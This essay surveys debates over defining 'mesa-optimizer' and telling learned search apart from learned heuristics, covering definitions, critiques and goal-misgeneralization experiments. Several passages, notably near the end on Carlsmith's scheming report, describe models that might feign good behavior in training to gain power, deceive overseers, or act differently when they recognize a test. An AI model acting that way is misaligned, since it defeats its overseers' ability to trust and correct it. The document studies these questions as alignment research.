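# Defining "mesa-optimizer": can learned optimizers be told apart from learned heuristics?

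## The 2019 definition and the cases that test it

A mesa-optimizer is a machine learning model that has learned through training to perform optimization itself, by searching possible answers, plans or actions for ones that score well on an internal criterion. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The prefix *mesa*, which they translate from Greek as "below", is a counterpart to *meta*. A meta-optimizer tunes the training process from one level above it, while a mesa-optimizer is one level below, in the model that training produces.

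Mesa-optimizer is a concept in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A model with its own goal could keep its skills in a new setting and use them for something nobody wanted. Many trained models may instead only apply heuristics, learned rules that map situations to good responses without comparing options against an objective. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the original definition, or any replacement, can be used to distinguish the two kinds of model.

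### Training, search and objectives

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, developers pick a loss function, which measures how bad the network's outputs are on given examples. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this step many times turns a network with random weights into one that performs the task. In reinforcement learning, where the network controls an agent acting in some environment, the steps increase the agent's expected reward. The finished network's weights determine how it gets from input to output, and nobody writes that procedure down.

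The procedure a model learns in training might be an optimization algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Because the search must be internal, whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs. A model that merely stores the correct output for each input is therefore never a mesa-optimizer. The search space can contain almost anything, including outputs, plans and policies. Gradient descent qualifies as an optimizer because it searches among settings of the weights, and planning programs qualify too. The system must also contain the objective and use it to rank the options. The paper does not specify how plainly the objective must be represented to count as explicit, and much of the later criticism concerns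 this requirement.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses TreeQN to illustrate what a learned optimizer could look like. TreeQN is a reinforcement learning agent whose designers built a tree search into its calculation of how good each action is. The paper suggests that a sufficiently expressive network could learn something similar without being designed to. The term "mesa-optimizer" would then refer to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

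The paper distinguishes three objectives. The base objective is the criterion the training process, or base optimizer, uses to choose among models. The mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to choose among its own options. The behavioral objective is the one an observer would infer from watching the system act. Formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers from behavior the reward that would explain it. Every object, even a brick, has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, since an objective can assign 1 to exactly what the object does and 0 to anything else.

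The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An alternative objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red would produce the same score every time in these mazes, so training cannot favor either. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent could do one of three things. It could go to the doors, which would make it robustly aligned in the paper's terms. It could wander and reach nothing. Or it could reliably travel to the red objects, which would make it pseudo-aligned, because its navigation has carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal has not. An observer of this pseudo-aligned agent would infer "reach red things" as its behavioral objective. Whether it also has a mesa-objective depends on how it works internally. It does if it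 plans routes and ranks them by whether they end at something red, but not if it steers toward red patches by reflex.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" separates these objectives because a competent system with the wrong goal is worse than one that breaks down. In a 2021 interview with the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, lead author Evan Hubinger explained why the definition depends on a model's internals. A model that runs a search and a model made of heuristics can give identical outputs throughout training but different outputs on new inputs. Which one training produces then depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favor some solutions, such as simpler ones, over others that score equally well. Those biases act on a model's internals, so a researcher who wants to estimate how often training will yield optimizers needs to know what an optimizer looks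 like inside.

The paper contains a small model of this kind of reasoning. Suppose an environment comes in *N* versions, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget of *P* bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend *f*(*x*) of them on finding an algorithm that itself applies *x* bits of optimization whenever it runs. It must spread what remains over all *N* versions, so each version receives

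(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits in total. If training picks the *x* that makes this sum largest, and if *f* climbs ever more steeply, the best *x* within the budget lies where *f*′(*x*) = *N*. Search at run time is worth buying until one more bit of it costs *N* bits of training. The more varied the environment, the more search the model should contain. The authors call this a toy with questionable assumptions, and for the present question one assumption matters most: the sum treats optimization inside the model and tuning of its heuristics as separate items in the account, which is the very distinction in dispute.

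A footnote in "Risks from Learned Optimization" says that the concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. The paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but acknowledges that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient". The definition would miss some dangerous models if search is unnecessary, and would include some models with no coherent objective if search is insufficient. The paper also concedes that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that this, together with the difficulty of reading neural networks, would make it hard to evaluate any particular model.

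### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

The 2019 paper's emphasis on internal structure comes partly from an earlier argument by Filan. He imagined a programmer who uses reinforcement learning to select a controller without realizing that the controller is itself optimizing for some metric that has so far tracked the reward. Filan wanted a definition that would let the programmer discover this from the source code before running it, since much of the point of a definition is to avoid running such controllers. This rules out defining an optimizer as something that one cannot usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming that it pursues a goal, because anyone with the code can compute its behavior mechanically.

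Filan criticized definitions that identify optimizers by their effects. Under such a definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap then counts as an optimizer of the water in the bottle, even though it is just a rigid object, because the water would evaporate or spill if the cap were missing or had a hole in it. (Filan credits this example to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher.) Requiring that an optimizer be easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism excludes the cap, since "a rigid thing of this shape" is a very short description. The requirement doesn't exclude Filan's second example, his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. If his liver stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard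 to think of anything the liver could do that would leave more money in the bank. The definition therefore counts the liver as optimizing his bank balance, although what it does is break down toxins and make proteins.

One proposed fix was to classify bottle caps and livers as only downstream of optimizers (the cap's designer and evolution). Filan answered that his liver would then count as downstream of an optimizer of his income, which is also wrong. Alex Flint's later definition excludes both objects because it requires a system to return to its target after disturbances.

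In those two cases, the test counts too much as an optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan added a case where it excludes a real one. He adapted a thought experiment about moral responsibility in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot had she decided otherwise. She seems responsible even though she could not have done anything else. In Filan's version, he plays Go by imagining the results of various moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or dies. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so the test implies that he is not optimizing to win, and perhaps that he is optimizing to lose.

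A commenter on the post disputes how much this proves. If Filan's goal is a win for his side, then failing to hand the game to Shin is a flaw in his optimization, and one could instead credit him with the goal of winning by himself. But the commenter concedes that Filan does not know Shin is there, and that an account of his goals has to allow for his mistakes. The commenter thinks the natural way to do that is to see the situation in the agent's own terms, which one would have to extract from the agent. A definition by effects would then still need facts about internals.

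The 2019 definition refers to the sort of fact Filan demanded but gives no procedure for finding it. On AXRP, he asked Hubinger to classify a deliberately awkward maze-navigating program. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of a path, and its function "my_maximizer" actually minimizes. The program acts by applying "my_maximizer" to "my_utility", so it takes the shortest route. Hubinger said that the mesa-objective must be the negative of the thing labeled utility, and that an interpretability tool able to read the labels but not the implementation would mislead its user. That is sensible, but maximizing a quantity and minimizing its negative are the same computation, and the code does not determine where the objective ends and the search begins. Filan then asked whether, given that real optimizers are imperfect, one should read the objective off the part that looks like a utility function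 or off whatever the program achieves. Hubinger replied with a narrower claim, that the term covers models that have a clean mechanistic description as a search for a coherent objective, and that many models have no such description. In a later review of his bottle cap argument, Filan wrote that to the best of his knowledge nobody had developed a definition of the kind he asked for.

### Selection and control

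Demski objected that the definition leaves out too much. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the mesa-optimization paper, he divided what people call optimization into two clusters. A selection process produces a candidate, learns how good it is and tries another, and only the final choice counts. Simulated annealing, for example, can try any number of bad candidates and lose only time. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and moves its fins, and every adjustment affects both the outcome and the options that remain. One can measure how well a selection process optimizes by comparing its choice with a random element of the space it searched. Doing the same for the missile requires imagining flights that never took place. The missile also need not contain an explicit representation of its goal.

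The 2019 definition covers selection only. Demski lined up some cases to show where that draws the border.

| System | Sensing and acting | Explicit target | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | None to speak of | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually a set temperature | No |
| Plant | Yes, in complex ways | None apparent | No |
| Guided missile | Yes, with a simple model of the world | Yes | Probably not; it follows formulas |
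| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the chess program is an optimizer in the 2019 sense. It is also a controller, because every move in a real game counts, and it chooses its moves by internal search. The missile is the hard case because it represents its target and works out how to reach it. It fails to qualify only because it uses a formula instead of comparing options. Demski thought that systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. He did not claim that the paper had missed the only correct distinction, and he saw a difference between the clusters that matters for safety. A misaligned controller could do severe harm, but a system that plans explicitly could also plan to deceive its overseers and turn on them later.

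Demski's distinction between selection and control is hard to make precise. Perfect feedback on each option does not separate the two cleanly, because chess programs select moves using only estimates of how good positions are, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Nor does it work to say that only the end result matters in selection, because evolution by natural selection, which Demski regards as clearly a selection process, acts on living populations as it goes. He ended by considering that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system more than two kinds of system. If that is right, a system's internals alone cannot determine whether it is an optimizer.

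A co-author of the 2019 paper endorsed the distinction in the comments and explained the choice. Given a very unfamiliar input, a selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument and would have preferred a purely behavioral distinction, since behavior causes the harm, but the team had not found one. The co-author's biggest worry about whether concern over mesa-optimizers was legitimate was that the concepts were vague. Demski replied that controllers of the missile type could be simple enough for training to find, and that a technique for preventing mesa-optimizers by penalizing heavy computation at run time would miss them. In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), he separated "mesa-search" from "mesa-control" and remained unsure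 whether to focus on the first.

### Humans, chests and keys

Matthew Barnett gave two more arguments for the same objection in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019). Humans, as products of evolution, are the literature's standard example of a mesa-optimizer, but Barnett argued that they don't meet the definition. A person making a decision usually weighs three or four alternatives at most, so heuristics have already ruled out most options before any comparison starts. He also saw little reason to think that the brain then scores the remaining few against an explicit objective.

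One commenter answered with an analogy about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Carol never does, and Bob spends an hour a day on it and otherwise lives like Carol. Behind five barriers, each 90% reliable, Carol stays put with 99.999% certainty, because all five would have to fail at once by chance. Bob, like Alice, will eventually arrange for them to fail together, so a prison architect has to group him with Alice even though he plans for only an hour a day. The analogy answers the complaint that humans search too rarely, but not the complaint about explicit objectives.

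In the comments to his post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger wrote that he uses "mesa-optimizer" for something that mechanistically implements search. He wrote that humans probably count but are "fairly non-central", and that a bag of heuristics probably does not count unless the heuristics guide a planning process or something like it. On AXRP he said that comparing all one's options before every muscle movement would take too much computation, and that a person who sometimes plans, and revises habits accordingly, is still doing search. As a contrasting example, he gave OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It plainly behaved as if it wanted to win, but he guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics that training had selected for winning, with no coherent mesa-objective behind them.

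Barnett's other argument doesn't depend on a view about brains. It uses a maze game he had proposed, in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce during training, so pursuing keys is a good stand-in for pursuing reward. A small feedforward network, which passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers without loops, could play well by moving toward a key if one is in sight and otherwise following the wall. In a maze with many keys and few chests, this network will hoard keys. It has acquired the wrong goal in every sense that matters to its owner, without doing any search. Barnett allowed that the network does make one selection at the last layer, where it outputs the action with the highest score. On a literal reading of the definition, even this resembles a search over a handful of options, and the definition gives no reason to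 exclude it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the game and trained feedforward networks on it, with twice as many chests as keys. They then reversed the ratio. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although only half the keys could be used. Occasionally an agent mistook the keys in its own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen, for keys in the maze, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and state that it can occur without mesa-optimization. Their experiment demonstrates the failure but does not rule out search in these networks, a question the paper expressly leaves aside.

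In a 2020 post, Hubinger responded to this kind of case by distinguishing objective robustness from inner alignment. Objective robustness means that the goal a model appears to pursue stays in line with the base objective in new conditions, whatever the model has inside. Inner alignment applies only to mesa-optimizers and means that the mesa-objective is in line with the base objective. The key hoarder fails at objective robustness, but it fails at inner alignment only if it contains a search. A co-author of the 2019 paper went further in a reply to Barnett, offering to drop the claim that dangerous agents are well described as optimizers. The co-author still wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it.

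Barnett pointed out that one might hope to make a network safe by using interpretability tools to find and read its objective, which works only if the network has an explicit objective. Whether the network performs search therefore matters to this plan, even if it makes no difference to whether the agent hoards keys.

### Does an optimizer need a fixed objective?

Language models raised a difficulty that neither side had considered in 2019. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether OpenAI's GPT-4 is a mesa-optimizer, one participant said it is not, because it can optimize for something when prompted to but has no objective that it pursues from one prompt to the next. Another replied that the same is true of gradient descent, which optimizes whatever function it is given and does nothing without one. If a fixed objective were required, gradient descent, the paper's own model case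 of an optimizer, would not qualify.

The first side answered with a distinction from programming. Gradient descent in general takes two inputs, the thing to improve and the objective to improve it by. There is a "base objective" only once a particular training run fixes the second input. By the same reasoning, they argued, a model has a mesa-objective only if its objective is permanently fixed, and in GPT-4 the prompt supplies the objective each time. The paper partly supports this reading, since it says that a mesa-optimizer's internal workings entirely determine its mesa-objective. However, the definition mentions only "some objective function" and does not require it to stay the same.

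Hubinger's remarks on AXRP support the looser reading. Filan had asked whether a person who plans the year, decides to play Go and then plans moves becomes a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because someone who reuses the same machinery is one optimizer, "optimizing for different things at different points". On that view, a system can be an optimizer even if its objective can be replaced, and John Wentworth later built a proposal around search processes that can be retargeted in this way. But a model could then meet the definition without having a single mesa-objective to compare with the base objective. A researcher would have to ask whether a prompt or some other part of the network sets the goal each time, and whether it will keep setting acceptable goals in conditions unlike those of training.

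## Definitions based on what a system does

The rival approach defines optimization by a pattern in outcomes, whatever algorithm produces them. A system optimizes if the world around it reliably ends up in a certain kind of state. Filan's bottle cap example shows that such a definition can easily include things that aren't optimizers, so its defenders have to specify exactly which pattern they mean.

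### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The Ground of Optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even if it is disturbed along the way. The system includes both the thing doing the optimizing and the thing being optimized, so an optimizer in the 2019 sense is only one part of it.

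Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It stores a running estimate *x* and minimizes the objective (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² = 2. On each pass it computes the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from the estimate. If the estimate starts at 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. After many passes, the estimate settles at 1.414. If somebody pauses the program halfway and changes the estimate to 3, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program still ends at 1.414. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change.

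This basin is smaller than Flint's description of it, which includes every number the computer can store. In the code he prints, a negative estimate leads to −√2, and an estimate above about 22 makes each step overshoot further than the last, so the estimate never settles. This is compatible with his definition, since he holds that every basin has an edge.

A crew building a house shows the same pattern, because they will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down overnight. Billiard balls in motion don't show it, because if someone moves one of them, they all come to rest somewhere else.

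Flint compares optimizing systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley will still get there after a push, but a barrier will stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Many systems fall between the ball alone and the ball with a robot, so Flint thinks optimization comes in degrees. Duality is how clearly one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it optimizes. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, but a growing tree can't be divided this way. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target without making it any worse at reaching its target. Editing a few memory cells will make the robot put the vase somewhere else. To make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, one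 would have to make the same genetic edit in all its cells.

The bottle cap fails Flint's test because water that starts in the bottle stays there, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. Flint counts a person earning money, together with the economy, as an optimizing system, and the liver as a necessary part of it. But he denies that "is the liver an optimizer?" needs an answer, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting". Filan replied that he does consider livers optimizers, since they keep the body in balance, but that he had asked whether his liver optimizes his income, and he thinks it plainly does not.

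A trained network is also part of a larger system, so Flint's position casts doubt on whether it makes sense to ask if the network is an optimizer. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested a test for individual programs. Under this test, a program solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns the whole into an optimizing system. The key-hoarding network from the maze game would pass, because the keys tend to end up in its inventory wherever it starts. Shah noted that accounting software would also pass, because the software and an accountant together converge on correct books. He considered it an advantage that "search" and "mesa-objective" are less natural notions in this framework.

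Flint's account cannot separate a learned optimizer from an equivalent set of heuristics by behavior alone, because both would reach the same target from the same starting points. Retargetability might separate them, since a planning program could have its goal stored in one place, where it could be changed, while retargeting a set of heuristics might take many coordinated changes. But testing for retargetability means altering the network's internals. Wentworth later built on the idea of retargetability in an account of search.

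### Solvers without a path, and attractors without a mind

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that optimization does not have to take time. His counterexample is a program that minimizes a bowl-shaped function by algebra. Given (*x* − 3)², it would derive the slope, 2(*x* − 3), set this to zero and return 3. The program finds the minimum, but it has no running estimate that moves toward the target and could recover from a disturbance.

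Flint asked why dependence on time was an objection, and whether it was just inelegant that one cannot tell from a single moment whether optimization is happening. Wentworth answered that an optimization problem makes no reference to time, so it would be surprising if solving one had to. They also discussed the iterative steps hidden in many direct methods. The quadratic formula, for instance, requires a square root, which a computer may find by successive approximation. Wentworth responded that such a step optimizes a subproblem, whose objective differs from that of the full problem. An AI built this way could have well-aligned subproblem solvers and still be misaligned as a whole.

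Another participant defended the definition by pointing to the memory cell that receives the answer. The cell can start with any content and always ends up holding the solution, so it has a basin and a target. Wentworth replied that the same is true of any deterministic program that outputs something, and the participant accepted this. The definition thus seems either to exclude a clear optimizer or to include nearly every program. The same problem applies to a feedforward network, which also answers in one pass, unless one considers it together with an environment that it acts on repeatedly.

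Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agency, also criticized the definition in a review of the essay. She argued that its clause about disturbances is redundant, since a disturbance that leaves a system inside its basin cannot stop it from reaching the target. Without that clause, the definition describes an attractor, a standard concept in the mathematics of systems that change over time. Flint makes this connection himself, so her criticism is more a complaint about novelty than a refutation, but it suggests that the definition covers many uninteresting things. A later essay, *Defining optimization*, treats simple attractors as "boring optimization", which most definitions will include even though people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive.

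Kosoy's more serious objection was that the definition omits learning. In her view, an agent can steer a class of possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If the definition leaves this out, she argued, the study of "optimization risks" has to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from AI. Flint had already granted much of this in the comments. Asked about a black hole placed in the middle of a galaxy, he agreed that it would qualify, compared it to a ball rolling downhill, and said that he did not yet have a very good definition of agency.

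Flint was more reluctant to replace the target set with a scale of better and worse states. A commenter had proposed this to cover someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, for whom no speed is the final target. He replied that one can always invent an ordering of states that makes a given system look like an optimizer. One could require the ordering to be simple, or simpler than competing explanations, but he found that "quite dicey". His own definition has a similar weakness, since, as another commenter observed, one can enlarge any basin at will by describing the system with dummy variables that it always resets to zero.

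### Goals that help to predict behavior

Several researchers have tried to define the requirement for a better explanation precisely. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the view that we can legitimately attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two kinds of description. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is described by the function it optimizes, with some allowance for mistakes. An observer starts out undecided between the two, watches the system, and calculates

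P(agent | behavior) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

where *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability that a weighted mixture of agents would have produced the observed actions, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same for a mixture of devices. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not predict the curve of its path and Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, as its rule and its goal are about equally short.

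In their test environment, a triangle moves around a grid with four colored balloons. A device's move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts and roughly 10<sup>14</sup> possible deterministic devices. An agent has one of four goals, each of which is to reach a particular balloon. If the triangle takes the shortest route to the red balloon, a single goal explains every move, while the device description requires learning the response to each context separately. If the triangle follows the walls, a short table of reactions explains its moves better than a goal does.

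The result depends on how the descriptions are weighted. If devices can be any computer program, weighted by length, they include an interpreter that can run every agent. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter, which limits how strongly the evidence can favor agency. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for computing time as well. But if agents are not also penalized for the time they spend planning, everything may look like an agent, and they suggest adding a penalty for agents to compensate. They accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer, as the paper's subtitle indicates.

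This method cannot tell a learned optimizer from heuristics with identical behavior, and it isn't meant to. The paper's example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without the program's tree search. Orseau and colleagues call the network "entirely reactive" but think it is a strong candidate for the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

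MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the contest with a score. They take a candidate utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and ask how much better one can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues that utility than by guessing at random. The assumption should add as little else as possible, so for each level of success they use the most random policy that achieves it. In standard reinforcement learning problems, these policies form a family π<sub>β</sub>. The number β sets how strongly the policy favors actions with higher expected utility, and β = 0 means random choice. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

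MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[ Σ ( log π<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum is over the system's decisions, where *d* is the action the system takes, *s* is the situation, and *n* is the number of available actions. E is the average over the system's actual behavior.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy in the family also goes toward it 80% of the time, and its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the outcome is to be an accident. Doubling all utilities doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for anything it cannot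 influence.

If the goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the best fit. The class must exclude some functions. Otherwise it will contain one that rewards exactly what the system does, and any predictable system will get the maximum score, like the brick with its trivial behavioral objective. MEG also gives the same score to a mouse that plans and a mouse that follows a two-line rule, since it takes only the probabilities of their actions as input.

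*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal criterion by which a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For example, on an icy floor where stepping left carries a mouse to the right, a mouse that wants cheese on its right and knows about the ice will step left. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this criterion as "functional agency" and includes the condition that the system be aware of the change. The criterion gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a degree of agency. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, it also requires someone to first label which variables in the causal model are events and which are the mechanisms behind them.

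Because this criterion concerns what would happen under changed conditions, it can separate two systems that have behaved identically so far, unless they would also adapt identically. For trained models, it is also unclear whether adaptation through retraining counts. A network of fixed reflexes won't change its behavior on the ice by itself, but training it on ice would produce different reflexes. If retraining counts, the criterion reveals little about what is inside the finished network. If it doesn't, a network that plans with a fixed and outdated picture of the floor fails the criterion, as the reflexes do. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) contrasts its approach with a definition of agents that takes a system's creation into account. Its own approach ignores how a machine came about and checks whether its internal states can be read consistently as beliefs about a partly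 hidden environment, so it does not rely on behavior alone.

Researchers also use a looser term, "goal-directedness", and mean different things by it. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah ties it to generalization, in that a goal-directed system keeps pursuing its goal in new situations. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo treats it as a cluster of cognitive traits that a system can have to varying degrees, including planning, coherence and flexibility in adapting plans. Adam Shimi and two co-authors reviewed the literature in 2021 and drew from it a set of tests that any definition should address, such as whether attributing a goal to the system helps explain what it does, how well the goal generalizes, and how far ahead the system looks. Shimi stressed that these tests were not themselves a definition.

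### Risk research without the definition

Much research on misaligned AI doesn't depend on a settled definition of "mesa-optimizer". A model shows goal misgeneralization if it stays competent but appears to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skillfully. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer. Their formal definition uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. It requires that the system earn little reward in the new environment and that its behavior there still fit a description of it as an agent better than a description of it as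 a device.

Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They prompted the language model Gopher with examples of evaluating an expression after asking for the values of its two unknown variables. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still generated a needless question before the answer. In another example, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When its partner instead visited them in the wrong order, the agent still followed and collected penalties. These cases count as goal misgeneralization whether or not the models contain any search.

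Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) concerns the danger that had made mesa-optimizers seem most worrying, which is that a model might behave well in training for strategic reasons. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AIs, gain power later. A model that wants high reward for its own sake may act the same way in training, but it isn't a schemer. His definition is therefore not behavioral either, and anyone who applies it needs evidence about motives. Carlsmith assumes that the models are goal-directed and understand that they are in training, but he does not require them to have an explicitly represented objective or a separate search procedure.

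Researchers could look for this kind of evidence without a theory of how a model reaches its decisions. A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to help its users will usually do the same thing, because graders usually reward what users want. Researchers could teach a model that its grader and its users want different things, then observe whose wishes it follows. This test would resemble Kenton and colleagues' criterion, but it would change the model's beliefs about the consequences of its actions rather than the consequences themselves. The result would mean little unless the model had absorbed the new belief and acted on it.

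Such tests work only if researchers think beforehand of a situation in which the possible goals lead to different behavior. In the original CoinRun levels, the agent always reached the coin and the end of the level at the same time, so a score like MEG would have been equal for both goals no matter how long researchers observed the agent. Its behavior distinguished the two goals only after researchers moved the coin. For a more capable model, nobody can list every such situation, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Hubinger and colleagues had hoped that describing the model's internal algorithm would help predict its behavior in untested situations.

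## Whether search and heuristics are different kinds of computation

Describing a model's algorithm can help with such predictions only if search and applying heuristics are different kinds of computation. John Wentworth thinks they are, but he distinguishes them differently from the 2019 paper. Proponents of shard theory expect trained networks to plan without a single overall objective. Others think search and heuristics differ only in degree.

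### General-purpose search

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, defines search by its input and output. A general-purpose search process takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. Wentworth noticed that people who doubted that training would produce search were often picturing "babble and prune", in which a program generates whole plans and throws away the bad ones. He gives the example of planning a grocery trip with a nearly full calendar and a dozen stores nearby, where the planner settles the time first and leaves the choice of store for later. Frozen food needs to go straight into the freezer, so the trip should come just before going home, probably late in the day. Each step rules out a huge number of plans without examining any of them.

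Route-finding programs such as A* also avoid comparing complete routes. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, A* works out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and uses a heuristic to decide which of them to extend. Wentworth explains how a system could produce such heuristics for itself by relaxing a problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. If a maze had no walls, the shortest path would be a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line can guide a search of the real maze. Suppose one partial path has covered 5 meters and ends 10 meters from the exit in a straight line, while another has covered 7 meters and ends 6 meters away. A* adds the distances, gets 15 and 13, and extends the second path. Walls can only make a route longer, so the straight-line distance never overestimates the remaining distance, and A* still finds the shortest route.

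The same method works for groceries, where the planner first ignores everything except the calendar. Heuristics produced this way depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a guide to any destination in the maze, and a busy person can also start with the calendar when planning a vacation. Wentworth therefore treats heuristics as parts of search, and says that search is distinctive because it is retargetable. Flint had used "retargetable" for systems that a tiny physical change can redirect, whereas Wentworth means that the process can take a different goal as input.

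Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that this definition is too broad. Inverting a matrix can fit a line to almost any set of data points, so it finds the best answer to many different problems, but it never compares candidates. Sourbut calls it a powerful heuristic and would reserve "search" for algorithms that propose options and evaluate them. In his sense, a person who thinks of matrix inversion, judges that it will work and applies it has searched, even if they considered no other option, because they could have rejected it.

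Wentworth uses "search" and "optimization" almost interchangeably, which fits his earlier objection to Flint that a program can minimize a function by algebra alone. Asked whether a lookup table would count as search, he answered that his definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. Whether a method counts therefore depends on how broad its range of goals is, but the definition sets no threshold. It also classifies some programs differently from the 2019 definition. A program that compares moves by one built-in goal is an optimizer in the 2019 sense but may not be general-purpose, and a general-purpose solver can work without comparing anything.

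### Reasons to expect search from training

Wentworth expects general-purpose search mainly because it is compact. The fewer of a network's weights a policy needs, the more settings of the weights produce it, because the remaining weights can take almost any value. Training is therefore more likely to find such a policy. When tasks vary widely, a single procedure for working out solutions takes up fewer weights than a separate solution for each task. "Risks from Learned Optimization" made much the same argument earlier, describing a mesa-optimizer as a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out.

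Wentworth also argues that solving subproblems by recursion favors a search that takes its goal as an input over one with a built-in goal. For example, a procedure that finds a route to Seattle can call itself to find a route to Sacramento only if it accepts different destinations. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, pointed out that the world also keeps producing new problems, whose answers nobody could have memorized, and Wentworth agreed that he had missed an important point.

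Ivan Vendrov, who had argued in an earlier post that gradient descent does not select for inner search, rejected the compactness argument. He thinks the usual training penalty on large weights favors networks with small weights, which need not have short descriptions. He also argued that if most of GPT-3's weights were free to vary, people should be able to shrink the model ten- to a hundredfold, but he put the practical limit at about twofold. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network with half its directions free already takes up an enormous share of the possible weight settings. A free direction may also be a mixture of many weights, so it can't simply be deleted.

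Vendrov conceded more on the rest of the case, calling general methods for producing heuristics a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained models. He wrote that Wentworth's post had changed his view substantially. He considered recursion an even stronger reason, but only for recurrent networks, which feed their results back through the same weights. Most language models use transformers, which don't do this.

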